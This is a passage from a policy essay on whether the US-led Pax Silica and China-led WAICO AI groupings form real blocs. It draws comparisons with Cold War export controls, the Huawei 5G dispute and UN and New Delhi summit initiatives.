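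| Saudi Arabia | Not listed in either | Up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s or equivalent for Humain | Humain platform built on a Chinese open model |
| Japan | Pax Silica | Nvidia | American and domestic models; Chinese ones for some lower-risk work |
| India | Pax Silica | Nvidia | American models, including Mythos Preview for some organisations; domestic models |

Group membership is a poor predictor of the other two columns. All six countries depend on Nvidia, including the one that has joined only the Chinese group. The models are mixed, and the only two countries that built national language models entirely on American foundations are both in WAICO. The six cases were chosen because they are interesting, so they do not represent the world, and a table that included Cuba and Norway would look much more divided. But these are the countries that would have to take sides if two blocs formed.

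### Applying a test for a bloc

A group of states is a bloc in the strong sense if its members follow common rules, cannot join a rival group, and would lose something important by leaving.

Pax Silica's declaration does not forbid members from joining anything else, but the State Department's statement does, or comes close. Because the statement uses the word "substantively", officials can decide later what counts. Kazakhstan had already signed both agreements when the department made the statement, and nothing made public by early December suggests that Washington has expelled it. Xinhua reports that joining WAICO does not affect a country's cooperation with others. Beijing can easily offer this while it is still recruiting, but its terms could become stricter once the organisation has something valuable to withhold.

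The two groups also have few common rules. Pax Silica's members promise to cooperate in enforcing their separate policies rather than to adopt a single one. The opportunity statement goes a little further by favouring growth over regulation, but the EU joined Pax Silica while keeping its AI Act, one of the strictest AI laws. WAICO's work on technical standards may have more effect in the long run. If its members all required government software to meet a standard that Chinese products met first, American suppliers would face a significant barrier. WAICO has not yet published such a standard.

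A country that left either group would directly lose very little. If the State Department divided the whole $250 million fund equally among 24 members, each would get about $10 million. Kazakhstan's data-centre project is worth up to a thousand times that. The risk to Kazakhstan is that the Commerce Department could require licences for its chips, a decision that would not depend on whether Kazakhstan belonged to Pax Silica.

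Pax Silica could become a bloc fairly quickly, because Washington would not have to negotiate a treaty. It could announce that members in good standing may buy chips freely and that anyone who joins WAICO may not. Singapore would be the hardest test. Its factories make roughly one in ten of the world's chips, and expelling a founder would damage the group. Other governments will see the State Department's rule as a bargaining position if Singapore joins WAICO and keeps its place in Pax Silica, and as firm if Singapore quietly decides not to join.

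Britain and Germany may be less free than Singapore to choose their alignment. Anton Leicht and Sam Winter-Levy told Chan and Tang that alignment with the United States may be vital for such countries' data-centre and chip deals, and that their access to advanced AI "depends on the whims of policymakers in Washington and Beijing". This dependence is more worrying than group membership because a country cannot end it by resigning.

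### Cold War export controls

The obvious precedent is the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, which the United States and its allies used from 1950 to 1994 to keep military and advanced civilian technology from the Soviet bloc. It eventually had 17 members: every NATO country except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia. Like Pax Silica, it had no treaty, but it did have common lists of restricted goods and a rule that any member could veto an exception, both of which Pax Silica lacks.

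Breaking CoCom's rules could bring serious penalties. In the early 1980s the Japanese company Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union machine tools that could shape quieter submarine propellers. After the sale became known, Congress barred the company's products from the American market for three years. CoCom comes much closer than Pax Silica to passing the test for a bloc.

The comparison with CoCom fails mainly because the United States is now restricting its own partners. CoCom's members restricted sales to an opponent and traded fairly freely with one another. In 2026 the United States cut its partners off from two models, then required Singapore to have licences for chips. The Soviet Union also had little advanced civilian technology that Western customers wanted, whereas China gives away models that Silicon Valley companies use, so a country that loses American supplies has an alternative.

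In the 1980s India, a non-aligned country, wanted an American Cray supercomputer for weather forecasting. Washington feared that India would use it for nuclear weapons or pass the technology to Moscow, and after long negotiations it sold India a less powerful machine with conditions on its use. India set up a centre to build a substitute, and the centre completed its first supercomputer, PARAM 8000, in 1991. Frontier models would be harder to replace with a domestic substitute because they become outdated so quickly.

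### The dispute over Huawei

From 2018 the United States pressed other countries to keep the Chinese company Huawei out of their 5G phone networks, arguing that Beijing could use the equipment to spy on them or shut the networks down. Australia banned Huawei that year. Britain allowed it a limited role in January 2020, but six months later ordered operators to remove its equipment by the end of 2027, because new American restrictions on Huawei's chips meant Britain could no longer be sure of the company's supplies.

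Countries' decisions on Huawei followed alliances only loosely. Hungary, a NATO member, kept the company, while India left it out of its 5G trials. The United Arab Emirates also kept it, partly causing talks on buying American F-35 fighters to stall in 2021. So American pressure could produce something like a bloc when Washington threatened serious consequences, but with many exceptions.

Phone networks are a poor analogy for downloaded AI models, which are easier to isolate and replace. A phone operator installs antennas on thousands of masts, keeps them for a decade and needs the manufacturer's updates throughout. Replacing them costs billions. A bank can run Alibaba's Qwen on an isolated server today and switch to Google's Gemma next month, or use both. Washington therefore has a weaker security argument against downloaded Chinese models than against Chinese network equipment, and countries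 have less reason to commit to one side's models. The analogy works better for Chinese data centres and chips, which are expensive, last for years and need maintenance.

AI also differs from 5G in who the suppliers are. American companies did not make complete 5G networks, so Washington asked countries to buy from Ericsson in Sweden or Nokia in Finland. With AI, it is asking them to depend on American companies that it has already ordered to stop serving foreigners. When India joined Pax Silica in February, Helberg said "no to weaponised dependency" (The Tribune's *As we sign Pax Silica declaration we say no to weaponised dependency* (2026)), a position that was considerably harder to defend four months later.

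### What the United Nations and the New Delhi summit offer

A state that does not want to join either camp can turn to the United Nations, where every country has a vote. In 2024 the General Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe AI and a Chinese one on helping poorer countries develop AI, and each power supported the other's resolution. The next year the Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, whose first meeting is planned for Geneva in July 2026.

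Few small governments can afford a laboratory like Britain's AI Security Institute, so the panel's regular independent assessments could help them judge what American and Chinese companies tell them. But the panel's experts have no right to examine restricted models, so they will depend largely on what developers and governments choose to share about the most dangerous capabilities.

Secretary-General António Guterres has also proposed a fund of about $3 billion for AI in developing countries. At $300,000 for an eight-chip server, the whole sum would buy 80,000 chips, with nothing left for buildings and electricity. On the cautious assumptions used earlier for a national service, those chips could support about 210 million light chatbot users or two million heavy agent users. That would make a real difference to health workers and schools, but it would not give anyone a frontier model, and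 governments have to contribute the money first.

China finds it easier than the United States to support the UN's role in AI. American officials have rejected global governance of AI outright, while Beijing gives up little by supporting the UN, which cannot order a Chinese company to release its weights. WAICO's members say they will uphold the UN Charter, and Guterres attended the signing in Shanghai. The Shanghai Cooperation Organisation has backed a central role for the UN in AI decisions and welcomed the UN's resolution on capacity-building, according to Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*. India and Kazakhstan belong to both that organisation and Pax Silica, so support for the UN does not split countries into two clear camps either.

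The AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026 was the first global AI summit held in a developing country. Nearly 90 governments and organisations, including the United States and China, endorsed its declaration. They took note of a charter on spreading access to basic AI resources, but it is voluntary and obliges no one to supply models or chips. They also supported shared collections of successful applications and safety tools. Using these, a district hospital in Ghana could, for example, copy a screening system that works in Tamil Nadu, which may do more good than access to Mythos would.

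India's example may be more useful than the declaration. Its government has assembled more than 38,000 processors and rents them to Indian researchers and startups for less than a dollar an hour. Several smaller countries could share a similar system, each paying for the hours it used, so that none would have to fill a data centre alone. They would still have to buy most of the chips from Nvidia, and the November rule would complicate putting them in Indonesia or Brazil.

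Vashistha (2026), in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race*, argues that countries other than the US and China have little say in how companies and governments build, test and govern AI. The UN and the AI summits do let them take part in the discussion. India gained more than that at the New Delhi summit by bargaining separately. It hosted the event, which was about sharing AI with everyone, joined the American group while it was under way, and by June had organisations using the Mythos Preview. Few other governments at the summit had a large enough market to try this.
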